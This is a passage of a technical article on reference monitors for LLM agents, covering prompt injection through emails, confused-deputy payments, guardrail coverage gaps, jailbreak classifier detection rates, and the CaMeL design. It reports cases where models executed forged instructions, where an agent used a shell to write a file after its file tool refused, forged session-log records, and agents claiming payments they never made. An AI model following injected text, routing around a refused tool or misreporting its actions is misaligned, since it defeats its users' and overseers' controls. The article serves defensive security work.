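# Reference monitors in LLM agent systems: enforcing policy between clients, agents and tools

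## What a reference monitor is, and the three boundaries of an agent system

A reference monitor is a component that checks every action a program attempts against a policy before the action takes effect. The program can neither bypass nor alter the monitor. The idea comes from operating-system security in the early 1970s, where the programs belonged to users of a shared computer and the actions were reads and writes of memory and files. Recent work applies the idea to LLM agents, which are systems in which a large language model (LLM) chooses the next step and ordinary software carries it out, for example by sending an email, editing a file or paying a bill.

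Agents need this check because they read text from people other than their users, and that text can steer the model. A monitor can refuse the resulting action without changing the model. It can be placed at several points in an agent system, and its position determines which actions pass through it and how much of what led up to them it can take into account.

### Three requirements from 1972

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Available systems could not adequately defend against a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write and run any program. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported an expert panel's conclusions on this problem, which centred on the concept of a reference monitor. Under this concept, the system checks every reference a program makes to another program, data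 or a device against a list of the types of reference that the user or program is authorised to make. The list can take the form of a matrix, with a row for each subject (a user or a program), a column for each object (a file, a device or another program) and entries such as "read" or "execute". Anderson called the hardware and software that implement the concept the reference validation mechanism. Later writers often drop this distinction. For example, *Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter, calls the rules the "protection system" and the mechanism that enforces them the reference monitor.

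The mechanism had to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough that its analysis and tests could be shown to be complete. It had to be tamper-proof because a monitor cannot constrain a program that can rewrite it. Anderson required constant invocation because of exemptions. If the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must also be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. Size matters because nobody has a basis for certifying a system without some way to establish that its one security mechanism works correctly in all cases. Attack exercises could not replace this verification. The "tiger teams" that tried to break into systems had succeeded every time so far, and if one ever failed, the only safe conclusion would be that the system's security was unknown.

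His worked example was a commercial machine, the HIS 635 with the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a reference monitor of a kind. But for input and output, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with the bounds check switched off. That arguably made the supervisor the real monitor, but with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and penetration exercises had already succeeded against it. An agent system has a similar gap when a monitor checks every tool call and one of the tools is a command shell. The monitor checks the command line, but any programs that command starts may act without further checks.

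Anderson also listed the assumptions behind the concept, including physical security, protected communication lines, working hardware and reliable identification of every user at all times. Identification causes the most trouble for agents, and Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), made it part of the requirement. Their principle of complete mediation is that the system must check every access to every object for authority, during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. If the system saves the result of a check to avoid repeating it, it must update that result when authority changes. It also needs a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a wall around each object, with a door and a guard who checks that something the visitor has matches something the guard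 knows. An agent that pays a bill can present a valid credential, but the credential doesn't show whether the request to pay came from the agent's user or from a stranger's email.

Two more of their principles recur in agent monitors. Fail-safe defaults means refusing anything that no rule permits. This makes mistakes easier to detect, because somebody soon notices when a missing permission blocks something legitimate, but a missing prohibition may never attract attention. Least privilege means giving each program only the authority its job requires.

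### Enforcement, decision and verdict

A monitor's work can be split between two components. The enforcement point intercepts an action, the decision point evaluates the policy and produces a verdict, and the enforcement point carries it out. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) makes a similar division between a mechanism that detects the program's next step and forwards it, and one that determines whether the policy allows that step. Detection can account for most of the overhead. If the relevant steps are file accesses, the check adds little overhead because the operating system already takes control at each one. If every machine instruction counts as a step, the monitor has to run at every instruction.

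In agent systems, the decision point is often a policy engine. According to the survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), AgenticRei reduces each tool invocation to a triple of subject, action and resource, evaluates it against its policy outside the LLM, and returns a decision with obligations attached. Moving the policy out of the model doesn't guarantee predictable decisions. In CUGA, another system in the survey, an LLM can be used to choose between conflicting natural-language policies. An engineer can inspect where such a decision happens, but can hardly verify it in Anderson's sense, because no test of a language model is complete.

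Tamper-proofness tends to get less attention than it did in 1972. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which actions runtime controls check, reports that most access-control systems for agents run the decision procedure inside the agent's own process. This does little harm while the agent can act only through its tools, but it does much more once the agent can run code in that process. *Agenra* (2026), which presents an authorization language for agents, acknowledges that its own implementation has this limit. The boundary between agent and monitor depends on the identity of Python objects within one process, which does not isolate arbitrary Python code.

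The monitor can return one of four verdicts. *Allow* lets the action proceed. *Deny* blocks it; in Schneider's model the monitor then terminates the program, whereas an agent monitor can return an error and let the model try something else. *Alter* replaces the action with another, such as one with a smaller amount or fewer recipients. *Hold* postpones the action until a person or later evidence settles the matter. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "prescript" for the human version, a rule to follow before access that lets someone judge whether the access is needed.

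Software can also hold back an agent's actions. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that writes an agent's local changes to a shadow copy and puts outgoing messages in an outbox, then releases both once it has validated the task as a whole. If the agent needs the real result before it can continue, as when it fetches a web page, the monitor has to decide before the request leaves. The design of *Kairos* (2026) distinguishes these actions from those that can be delayed.

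### One turn of an agent

The harness is the software around the model. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, defines it as the layer that connects a model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment. The model only produces output, so the harness, or a tool that the harness runs, must carry out any action.

1. The client, which is the person or program that gives the agent its task, sends a request.
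2. The harness builds the context: standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the conversation so far and the new request, all joined into one sequence.
3. The model produces output from this context. The output may contain a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool name and arguments.
4. The harness parses the output, finds the tool call and runs the tool.
5. The harness adds the tool's result to the context, and the model produces its next output from the longer sequence.
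6. This repeats until an output contains no tool call. The harness sends that output to the client as the reply.

A client's request crosses the client-to-agent boundary at the start of a turn, and the agent's reply crosses it at the end. Tool calls go out across the agent-to-environment boundary, and their results come back across it. The "environment" is everything outside the agent that it reads or acts on, including files, processes, the network and outside services. The agent-to-agent boundary appears when an agent hands part of its task to another agent, which then runs its own turn with the sender as its client. A monitor's placement is the boundary where it operates.

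Policies for these boundaries concern higher-level events than Anderson's did. Classic monitors dealt with machine instructions and system calls. In FORGE, the system described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the basic terms of a policy describe calls to the LLM, messages between agents and the dispatch of tools. It is easier to write a sensible rule about a payment than about a memory address. However, *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, notes a new case in which an agent claims an operation that it never performed. For example, an agent may reply "I have paid the invoice" without making a payment call, which leaves the monitor no call to check.

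Each placement of a monitor has a coverage and a view. Its coverage is the set of actions that pass through the monitor, whether or not the monitor decides them correctly. Its view is the part of the system's history that the monitor can observe. A monitor in front of a bank's payment interface might cover every payment an agent makes but observe almost nothing that explains why the agent makes it.

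### Injected instructions and the confused deputy

When the harness builds the context, it puts the operator's instructions, the user's request and the contents of emails or web pages into one sequence, even though they have different authority. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by writing an instruction into something the agent will read as data, and the model follows it as though it came from the user. In the threat model of *Agenra*, the attacker can use documents, messages or tool results, and can influence which operation the agent attempts, with which arguments and in what order. A trustworthy tool doesn't prevent this, because a retrieval tool that works correctly will still return text that an attacker wrote.

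*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports tests in which Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 held back once they had detected a forged claim, but other models went ahead. In a fully logged re-run, models executed the requested action 509 times, and in 25 of those cases the same response stated that the claim behind the request was forged. That is only about 5 per cent, and newer models may do better. But a model's doubt cannot serve as the check, because the model can express doubt about an instruction and still carry it out.

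*Ring-0 by Default* concludes from the wider comparison with operating systems that any real defence must be a reference monitor outside the model. That is too strong if it means that training a model to resist injection achieves nothing, since a model that resists most attacks reduces harm. But such a model still lets some attacks through, and an attacker can try many times. It also doesn't meet Anderson's requirement that someone be able to verify the mechanism.

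Injection does its damage through authority the agent already holds, and this part of the problem is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write files in its home directory so that it could store usage statistics. It also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

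A confused deputy is a program, like this compiler, that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, but could not specify which one it was using for a given file. The obvious patches failed. Banning user output in that directory would have blocked people who were entitled to write there. A new system call let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications turned out to need more than two. Hardy instead proposed capabilities, tokens that both designate a file and authorize their holder to use it. The user would then have needed to give the compiler a token for the billing file, which the user did not have.

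The operating system examined the request and applied its rule correctly, and nobody bypassed a check. The company would have lost its billing records even if the system had met all three of Anderson's requirements.

### Two runs of one payment

The following small example shows injection and the confused deputy in one system. A user has an assistant agent that can read the user's inbox. A second agent, the payment agent, holds the credential for the bank account and has a tool called transfer, which takes a payee and an amount. S is a supplier.

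In run 1, the user asks the assistant to pay S's invoice for 840 euros. In run 2, the user asks only for a summary of the inbox, but an email from S contains an instruction to pay. In both runs, the assistant then asks the payment agent to pay S, and the payment agent calls transfer(S, 840 euros) with the same credential.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Pay S's invoice | Summarise the inbox |
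| Origin of the instruction to pay | The user | S's email |
| Assistant's request to the payment agent | Pay S 840 euros | Pay S 840 euros |
| Tool call | transfer(S, 840 euros) | transfer(S, 840 euros) |
| Credential | The payment agent's | The payment agent's |

The payment in run 2 may look normal, since S may be a real supplier and the user may owe the money. But the policy in this example allows a transfer only if the user requested that payment, and the user didn't request this one. The agent's credential gives it access to the payment system but doesn't establish that the payment is part of its task. OpenAI's guide makes the same distinction with an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but the renewal is a new contract and falls outside the task.

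### Which policies a monitor can enforce

Where to place a monitor for this policy matters only if a monitor can enforce it. Schneider answered this question in general for monitors that observe a program's steps as they happen and can only stop the program. Such a monitor judges one execution at a time, so the policy must amount to a test P that each execution passes or fails regardless of other executions. Two further conditions follow because the monitor cannot observe the future.

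- If P rejects a finite history, it must reject every continuation of that history. The monitor cannot wait for things to come right later, because the program might stop first.
- If P rejects an execution, it must already reject some finite beginning of that execution. Otherwise there is never a moment at which the monitor could step in.

A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property. It rules out some bad event that can be identified from a finite history and that nothing later can repair. Schneider showed that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

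A monitor can enforce access control, since the bad event is the forbidden access. It cannot enforce a demand that nobody wait forever for a resource, because after any finite wait the resource might still arrive. Restrictions on information flow cannot even be judged from a single execution, because whether the value of y reveals the value of x depends on what y would have been in other possible executions. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule that prevents the flow, but it will then also forbid some harmless executions.

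The converse does not hold, because a monitor cannot enforce every safety property. For example, "Nobody waits more than ten seconds" is a safety property, but time keeps passing even if the monitor halts the program. Schneider's monitors can only halt a program. A monitor that can also insert and suppress actions can enforce some policies that are not safety properties.

The payment policy fits Schneider's class because it is a form of history-based access control, which Basin et al. (2012) include in that class. A violation would occur at the transfer, and the monitor can check then whether the history contains the user's request. Schneider writes such policies as security automata, machines that read a program's steps one by one and change state. His first example forbids sending messages after reading a file. The automaton starts in a state for "no file read" and moves to another state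 at the first read. The second state has no transition for a send, so the monitor stops the program if it tries to send a message. A payment version would start in a state with no transition for transfer(S, 840 euros), move to a second state when the user requests that payment, and return to the start after one transfer. A monitor that can only stop the program could not enforce "Every invoice the user wants paid gets paid eventually", because stopping a program doesn't make a payment happen.

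The automaton can enforce a policy only on the steps that reach it. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep", and that a rule against sending has to include them all. In the payment example, the monitor must also receive the user's request, because the automaton cannot leave its starting state without it.

### The limit that the view sets

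Let h be the history of the system so far, and let v(h) be the part of h that a monitor at a given placement can observe. The monitor's verdict on the next action a can depend only on v(h) and a, whatever rule it applies. Suppose two histories h and h′ have v(h) = v(h′), but the policy permits a after h and forbids it after h′. The monitor returns the same verdict in both cases, so it either wrongly allows a after h′ or wrongly denies it after h.

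This is hard to get around. Memory doesn't help, because v(h) already contains everything the monitor has observed from the start. Replacing a list of rules with a more capable decision point, such as an LLM, doesn't help either, because it receives the same input after h and h′. A monitor that decides at random and allows a with probability p errs with probability p after h′ and 1 − p after h, so the two error probabilities always sum to one. A monitor that alters the action alters it the same way in both cases. Holding the action can help, but only if the monitor receives new evidence during the delay. For example, if it asks the user "did you request this payment?", the answer makes the two views differ.

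Runs 1 and 2 are such a pair for a monitor that observes only the transfer call, because the payee, amount and credential are identical. A ceiling on amounts, a list of approved payees or a daily cap would either allow both payments or block both. Such rules are still worth having, since they would stop a transfer of 84,000 euros or one to an unknown account.

Chen and colleagues make the same argument, treating the view as a projection of the execution history, and their example involves no attacker. An agent investigating a service failure reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to the team's chat channel. Each step is reasonable by itself, but together they leak the key from the logs into the message. They ran 45 multi-tool workflows with similar risks. Adapters modelled on existing defences intercepted 14 of the violations before they took effect,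 while Cordon, which tracks what each result derives from, intercepted all 45. Because the comparison used adapters instead of the original products, it supports the mechanism more strongly than any ranking of defences.

The monitor therefore needs to see enough to tell the two histories apart. One way is to give it provenance, a record of which sources a value or an action depends on, but a coarse record may not be enough. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a capability monitor under which an agent starts with a set of tools, trusted inputs can add to the set, and an untrusted read removes certain tools from it. Suppose such a monitor watches both agents and removes the transfer tool once the assistant has read the inbox. Run 2 then ends without a payment, as it should. But if the assistant has to open S's email in run 1 to find the invoice, the same rule blocks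 the payment that the user wanted, because the monitor records that an agent read something untrusted but not who wanted the payment.

The record also has to come from a component that injected text cannot steer. Suppose the assistant attaches a note to its message, "the user requested this payment", and the monitor relies on it. In run 2, an instruction in the email can lead the assistant to attach the same note. The monitor's view is then the same in both runs, so the note does not help it distinguish them.

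A monitor that sees only part of the system can misjudge an action's consequences as well as its causes. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) assumes a monitor that observes an abstraction of the system's state, and shows that this is enough when Eff ⊆ Req, where Req is the set of protected effects that the monitor verified in the request and Eff is the set that the action produces. If someone has replaced the transfer tool with a version that also sends the account history to a stranger, the monitor can rule correctly on the call and still fail to prevent the harm. A monitor that sees more of the system can still make mistakes if its reference data is wrong. *Agenra* considers a case in which the monitor looks up an address in a directory that an attacker has compromised, applies its rule correctly and approves the wrong address.

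In the payment example, the missing piece of history is the user's request, which crosses the client-to-agent boundary before the assistant opens any email or attempts a transfer.

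## Checking the request and the reply: guardrails in OpenAI's Agents SDK

A monitor at the client-to-agent boundary can check both the user's request and the agent's reply. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software library for building agents, calls its checks at this boundary "guardrails". A guardrail is a developer-written function that serves as the decision point. It takes some text and returns a result that includes a yes-or-no value, the tripwire. If the value is yes, the SDK's runner, the part of the harness that carries out the turn, acts as the enforcement point by raising an error and halting.

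### Which agents the checks cover

According to OpenAI's documentation page *Guardrails*, developers configure input and output guardrails on a particular agent. An input guardrail gets the same input as its agent and runs only if that agent is the first in the workflow. An output guardrail gets its agent's output and runs only if that agent is the last.

This matters when a system has more than one agent. Suppose the assistant in the payment example hands the conversation over to the payment agent. The payment agent's input guardrail will not run, because the assistant was the first agent to run. If the payment agent then writes the reply, the assistant's output guardrail won't run either. A developer who reads the payment agent's code will find an input guardrail there and may reasonably assume that it works.

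Tool guardrails avoid this problem because they belong to a tool and run every time an agent calls it. They sit at the agent-to-environment boundary. Before the call, a tool guardrail can allow it, reject it with a message that goes back to the model, or halt the run. After the call, it can replace the result. But tool guardrails work only on function tools, which a developer defines in code. They don't cover tools that OpenAI hosts or the SDK's built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and patching files. In the Japanese edition of the page, OpenAI adds that they don't cover handoffs from one agent to another either, although the model requests a handoff much as it requests a tool call.

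A developer can also mark a tool as needing a person's approval, which implements the verdict "hold". According to OpenAI's SDK guide *Guardrails and human review*, when the model calls such a tool, the runner records an interruption and returns a saved state instead of carrying out the call. The application collects a decision, possibly much later, and resumes the same run. Unlike input guardrails, approval also works for tools that belong to an agent deep in the workflow.

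| Check | Where it runs | When it runs | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input guardrail | First agent | Alongside the model by default, or before it | Halt the run |
| Output guardrail | Last agent | After the agent has produced its output | Halt the run and withhold the reply |
| Tool guardrail | Function tools that carry it | Before or after each call | Allow, reject or replace, halt |
| Human approval | Tools that require it | Before the call | Pause the run until someone decides |

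When one agent manages others, the guide advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect, rather than rely on input and output guardrails alone.

### What may already have happened

By default, an input guardrail runs in parallel with the agent. This saves time, but the agent may have used tokens or run tools by the time the guardrail triggers. The resulting error stops any further steps but doesn't reverse completed ones, so a payment that the policy forbids may go through even if the guardrail correctly catches the request. A developer can set the guardrail to run first, so neither the model nor any tool starts until the check has passed. The delay seems well worth it for an agent that can move money.

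An output guardrail cannot prevent tool calls because it runs after the agent has finished acting. It can withhold the reply if the application waits for the check to finish. OpenAI also publishes a separate library of ready-made guardrails. Its example programs include a fast mode that streams the output to the user while the checks run, and a slower mode that checks the whole output before showing it. In the fast mode, the user may read part of a forbidden reply before the check stops it.

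Policy also determines what happens when the check itself fails. By default in that library, a guardrail that fails to run, for example because of an invalid model name, returns a not-triggered result, and the system continues. A typo in a configuration file can therefore disable the check while the service keeps running. The documentation calls this "fail-safe mode", but Saltzer and Schroeder used "fail-safe defaults" to mean nearly the opposite. For cybersecurity work, however, OpenAI's guide recommends blocking the action if review times out or becomes unavailable.

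### What the monitor can observe

At the start of a turn, the monitor can observe the request and any earlier conversation. It can also observe which client sent the request, if the application has authenticated the client and passes the identity along. At the end of the turn, it can observe the final reply. It doesn't observe the emails and web pages that the agent reads in between, the tool calls, or the messages to other agents. AWS describes a similar gap in its Bedrock guardrails, which check each call to the model but not data that moves through the agent's tools.

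An indirect prompt injection usually enters through this gap, after the input guardrail has run. OpenAI's ready-made injection check, described in *Prompt injection detection*, therefore compares the agent's tool calls with the user's request instead of screening the input. In the documentation's example, a user asks for a half-hour meeting with a colleague, and the agent calls a calendar function but also requests a list of bank accounts. Neither the request nor the second call is suspicious alone, so the monitor needs both to detect the mismatch. On OpenAI's own benchmark, the default model caught 98.6 per cent of misaligned cases at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. CaMeL, the next design, goes further by deriving the permitted tool calls from the request in advance.

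### Exact rules and judgements about text

Some guardrails apply exact rules. They can check whether the client has an account, whether the account has used up its daily quota, or whether a reply contains a string in the format of a card number. The same input always gives the same verdict, and a reviewer can predict that verdict by reading the rule, which is close to what Anderson meant by verification.

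An exact rule can still be a bad one. The SDK documentation illustrates tool guardrails with a check for secret keys that looks for the characters "sk-" anywhere in the text. This would catch a key that begins with those characters, but it would also flag the phrase "risk-free" and miss the same key in an encoded form. Another sample on the page is meant to stop requests for help with maths homework, but its condition is reversed, so it triggers on everything else. OpenAI's other guide has the condition right. These mistakes are at least easy to find by reading the code.

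Other guardrails use a classifier, a model that predicts whether a text belongs to a category, such as attempted misuse. A classifier can detect a harmful request even when no rule anticipated its wording. But it also misses some harmful requests and flags some harmless ones, and reading its code doesn't reveal which.

### How often classifiers are wrong

Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardrailAgent*, compared three widely used classifiers with their own system. They used more than 1,400 harmful queries, covering ten types of jailbreak (a prompt written to make a model produce something it was trained to refuse), and 1,000 harmless prompts. Some of the harmless prompts involved role-play, which is common in both jailbreaks and ordinary use. They sent the attacks to three older models with weak protection of their own, so that stopping the attacks would depend on the guardrails. A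 jailbreak counted as detected overall if the classifier flagged either the prompt or the model's response.

| Check | Detected from the prompt | Detected from prompt or response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 33.2–39.5% | 33.2–39.6% |
| PromptGuard | 52.9–59.4% | (checks prompts only) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 67.6–69.4% | 69.1–73.1% |
| GuardrailAgent | 90.9–93.1% | 93.1–94.0% |

The ranges cover the three target models. Adding a check on the response improved detection very little. Part of the reason may be that the target models refused some attacks, which left the output check nothing to flag. Detection also depended heavily on the type of attack. PromptGuard caught every prompt built on two well-known templates but none that hid the request in a simple encoding. Llama Guard 4 caught every encoded prompt but only about half of those that used one of the templates.

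GuardrailAgent's higher figures come from comparing each prompt with a store of known jailbreaks and summaries of published attack methods. Its designers filled that store from widely used jailbreak datasets, so some of its lead may come from the store containing the same kinds of attack as the test.

Results also vary with the subject. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), OpenAI's moderation service blocked 46 per cent of harmful medical queries and raised almost no false alarms. Responses may be harder to judge than prompts. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 missed an average of 26.8 per cent of harmful prompts across six public benchmarks and 43.3 per cent of harmful responses across five.

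A classifier with a near-perfect published score may do worse in use. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using 105,000 samples of attacks and harmless text from 18 datasets. Their AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random attack above a random harmless text, was 0.996 when training and test samples came from the same datasets. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin tested on each dataset with classifiers trained only on the others. Many of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless text, so a classifier could do well by recognising the dataset. Guardrails that send text to a hosted model don't use activations, so the size of the drop may differ for them, but test data from the same sources as their training data probably inflates their scores too.

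OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* reports a test of its jailbreak check on 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks and half synthetic harmless dialogues. With GPT-4.1, the check caught every attack at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, but with the cheaper default, GPT-4.1 mini, it caught none at that rate. The smaller model probably gave its highest confidence score to more than 1 per cent of the harmless conversations, so no threshold could keep false alarms that low. The default was faster, with a median response time of 1.5 seconds against 3.0. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

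At a threshold where the default model caught 90 per cent of the attacks, 96.8 per cent of its alarms were correct. That share is high partly because half the conversations were attacks, and the model raised a false alarm in about 3 per cent of the harmless ones. Suppose a company's customers hold 10,000 conversations with its agent and ten of them are attacks. The check would catch nine attacks and stop about 300 harmless conversations. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more attacks.

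### Rules in the prompt

Instead of using a guardrail, a developer could write the rule into the agent's standing instructions: "Never make a payment that the user has not requested." This may well improve the agent's behaviour, but it isn't a monitor. *Ring-0 by Default* tests prompt rules against Anderson's three requirements and finds that they meet none. The model may not follow the rule, injected text can override it, and nobody can verify its effect. OpenAI similarly writes in its security guide that "Instructions alone are a weak defense".

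Moving a rule into code helps only for the routes that the code covers. *Ring-0 by Default* tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, each in a fresh container and all connected to the same model. In some runs, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, to test what the harness would block regardless of the model's behavior. In others, the model chose its own actions, with five runs for each condition. In the scripted runs, Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder even in the most permissive mode, but a shell command could write to the same place. When the model chose its own actions, it used the shell to write the file in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused. Five runs is a small sample, and the tests covered only one model in non-interactive use, but the scripted runs show a gap in the harness that doesn't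 depend on the model.

Claude Code and Codex CLI can also use a language model as a monitor that approves or refuses actions. The experiments exposed each monitor to five kinds of failure, including malformed replies and dropped connections. Both monitors blocked the action in every case, although the retries took one to three minutes. That is a safer default than the one in OpenAI's guardrail library. But the text these monitors read could still mislead them. Both read the action, which the agent wrote, and the one in Codex CLI also reads tool results and the agent's own justification. The experiments included no attempts to mislead the monitors, so they don't establish how often such attempts would succeed. An output guardrail that uses a classifier could be misled in the same way, because injected instructions can influence the wording of the reply it judges. An input guardrail is less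 exposed to third parties, since it reads the client's words before the agent has opened anything.

The user's request also needs protection after the check. The experimenters planted a forged record in a saved session, using the format of the session's own log. When the three agents resumed the session, each loaded the record as a message from the user in all eight of its runs. This attack requires write access to the log, which Claude Code and Codex CLI themselves have in their most permissive mode. A monitor that needs the user's request later should therefore keep its own copy where the agent cannot write.

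A rule in the prompt can also disappear before the model reads it, because the harness drops or summarises older parts of a conversation when it gets too long for the model's context. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) measured what happens to policy text at this stage by replaying recorded histories from two agent frameworks, AutoGen, with 1,672 points at which the agent was about to act, and OpenHands, with 324. The replays placed the policy either in protected system instructions or in an early message of the conversation, and varied how much other material competed for space.

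The policy survived every replay when it was in the protected place, but was often lost or weakened when it was in the conversation. One of AutoGen's methods for shortening the history kept the policy in 15 per cent of cases when other material filled half the available space, and in none when it filled three quarters or more. Two OpenHands methods preserved the policy until the other material filled the space, after which one dropped it and the other summarised it into a weaker rule. A user who writes "ask me before you pay anyone" at the start of a long session therefore risks having that instruction dropped or weakened.

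The fullest of the original recordings used only about 11 per cent of the available room, so the replays show how these methods behave when room runs out, but not how often that happens. In a separate test with five models, the policy was missing or damaged in 20 of 90 runs, but no model proposed a forbidden action in any run. The tool descriptions still contained hints of the policy, which may have helped. Santos-Grueiro recommends checking before each model call that every applicable policy fits, and stopping if any doesn't. In 48 overload cases, a harness that only repeated the applicable policies went ahead with an incomplete set 25 times. With the check, it stopped in those 25 cases. He also recommends enforcing the policy again when the agent acts, because a model can violate a rule that is in its context.

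### What the other placements lack

A monitor that checks only the request and the reply is poorly placed to stop injected instructions, since most of the harm in the payment example happens between the two. But clients can misuse agents too, sometimes without any tool call. If a client asks for dangerous instructions and the model writes them from memory, the reply itself is harmful, and a gateway in front of the tools has nothing to check. A guardrail on the reply can stop it from reaching the client, whether the cause was the client's request, an injected instruction or a mistake by the model.

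The client boundary is also the only one that the client's own words cross directly. Any later monitor that needs to know what the user wanted must rely on a copy of the request made here, or on another agent's account of it, which an injection may have shaped. The application also identifies the client here, through an ordinary login. OpenAI's security guide suggests creating a token for the task at this point, bound to the user and a permitted purpose, which the agent must later exchange for narrower credentials. A check at the client boundary can therefore limit actions it never observes, if another component enforces the limit.

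An output guardrail checks only what the agent returns as its answer. If the agent can also send email, a guardrail that blocks a customer's data in the reply does not stop the agent from emailing the same data to the client or anyone else.

### The verdict on the two runs

In run 1, an input guardrail allows an authenticated user's request to pay S 840 euros. In run 2, it allows a request to summarise the inbox. Both verdicts are correct because both requests are legitimate. The payment agent then makes the transfer in both runs, and the input guardrail does not check it. Unlike a monitor that observes only the transfer, the guardrail receives different requests in the two runs, but it fails in run 2 because the transfer is outside its coverage.

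An output guardrail might detect the problem in run 2 if the reply mentions the payment and the guardrail can check it against the original request. By then the money has been sent, and blocking the reply would also keep the user from learning about the payment, unless the application raises an alarm another way. If the reply contains only the summary, the guardrail can't detect the problem because the reply shows no sign of the payment.

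A tool guardrail on `transfer` checks the payment, but if it receives only the payee and the amount, it must treat both runs the same way. The SDK's human approval can distinguish the runs because the user answers differently in each. However, the user must also confirm every payment they have already requested.

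## Fixing the allowed actions from the user's request: CaMeL

The tool guardrail on `transfer` had no access to the user's request. CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), brings that request to the tool boundary as a program. Before the agent opens any email, a model translates the request into code, and the agent can then make only the tool calls in that code.

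### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on the dual-LLM pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison described in April 2023. In this pattern, a privileged model can trigger tool calls but never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model with no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into named variables, which the privileged model can refer to without seeing their contents.

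In CaMeL the privileged model acts as a planner, and a task runs as follows.

1. The planner receives the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When the program calls a tool, the interpreter makes the call and stores the result in a variable. The planner doesn't see the result.
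3. When the program needs a value from free text, such as the amount on an invoice, the interpreter sends the text to the quarantined model with a question and a schema, which fixes the form of the answer.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and its permitted readers.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels of the arguments against a policy for that tool. It then makes the call, refuses it or asks the user.

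Willison illustrates this with a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. The program fetches the email, asks the quarantined model for an address and passes the answer to the function that sends mail. The schema accepts only an email address, so the quarantined model cannot return a new instruction, though a misleading email could still cause it to return the wrong address.

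*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the design to agents that operate a screen, distinguishes control-flow integrity from data-flow security. Separating the models guarantees control-flow integrity, meaning that the planner alone fixes which calls can run, in what order and under what conditions. The main limit of separation is that it doesn't guarantee data-flow security, so untrusted text can still manipulate the arguments of those calls or the values that decide between branches. This is why CaMeL also needs labels.

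The interpreter is the reference monitor, and is both the enforcement point and the decision point. It meets Anderson's requirement of constant invocation because neither model can reach a tool except through it. The planner is harder to verify because it is a language model. An email cannot steer it, but it reads the tool descriptions before writing any code, so it would read any text an attacker had put in them.

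### Labels and policies on arguments

Suppose the interpreter reads an email that S sent to the user. It records S and the mailbox among the email's sources, and S and the user as its permitted readers. If the program computes a value f(x, y) from two others, the labels combine:

- sources(f(x, y)) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)
- readers(f(x, y)) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

A value's labels therefore record every source that contributed to it, and only people who may read all of its inputs may read the value. An answer from the quarantined model inherits the labels of all the model's input. These labels may be stricter than necessary, because the answer may depend on only a small part of that input, but the interpreter cannot reliably determine which part.

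The policies are ordinary functions that a developer writes for each tool. A policy for sending a file might require every recipient to be a permitted reader of the file. A policy for payments might require the account number to come from the user or the user's saved payees. Neither policy depends on whether a text looks like an attack, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording the text.

These policies work only if a tool call itself shows what it will do. A call to `transfer` does, but a click at a given screen position could approve a payment or close a window, depending on what is displayed there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* points out that this makes argument policies hard to apply to agents that work by clicking.

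### The two payments under CaMeL

To put the payment example to CaMeL, assume that the interpreter can call the payment agent's `transfer` tool directly. In run 2 the user asks for a summary of the inbox, and the planner might write this:

```python
emails = read_inbox()
summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise these emails", emails, Text)
reply(summary)
```

S's email contains an instruction for the agent to pay. The quarantined model reads it and may well try to follow it, but that model has no tools and the program contains no transfer. So the agent makes no payment, even if there is no payment policy and nobody recognises the injection. The injection can still change the summary. The user might read "S's invoice is overdue and you must pay today" and pay by hand. CaMeL does not aim to stop attacks that change only the text of an answer.

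In run 1 the program must contain a transfer. If the user's request includes the figure of 840 euros, the planner can write that number into the code, and nothing in the email can alter it. But a user may just as naturally write "Pay S's invoice", and then the amount has to come from the email:

```python
invoice = find_email(sender="S", subject="invoice")
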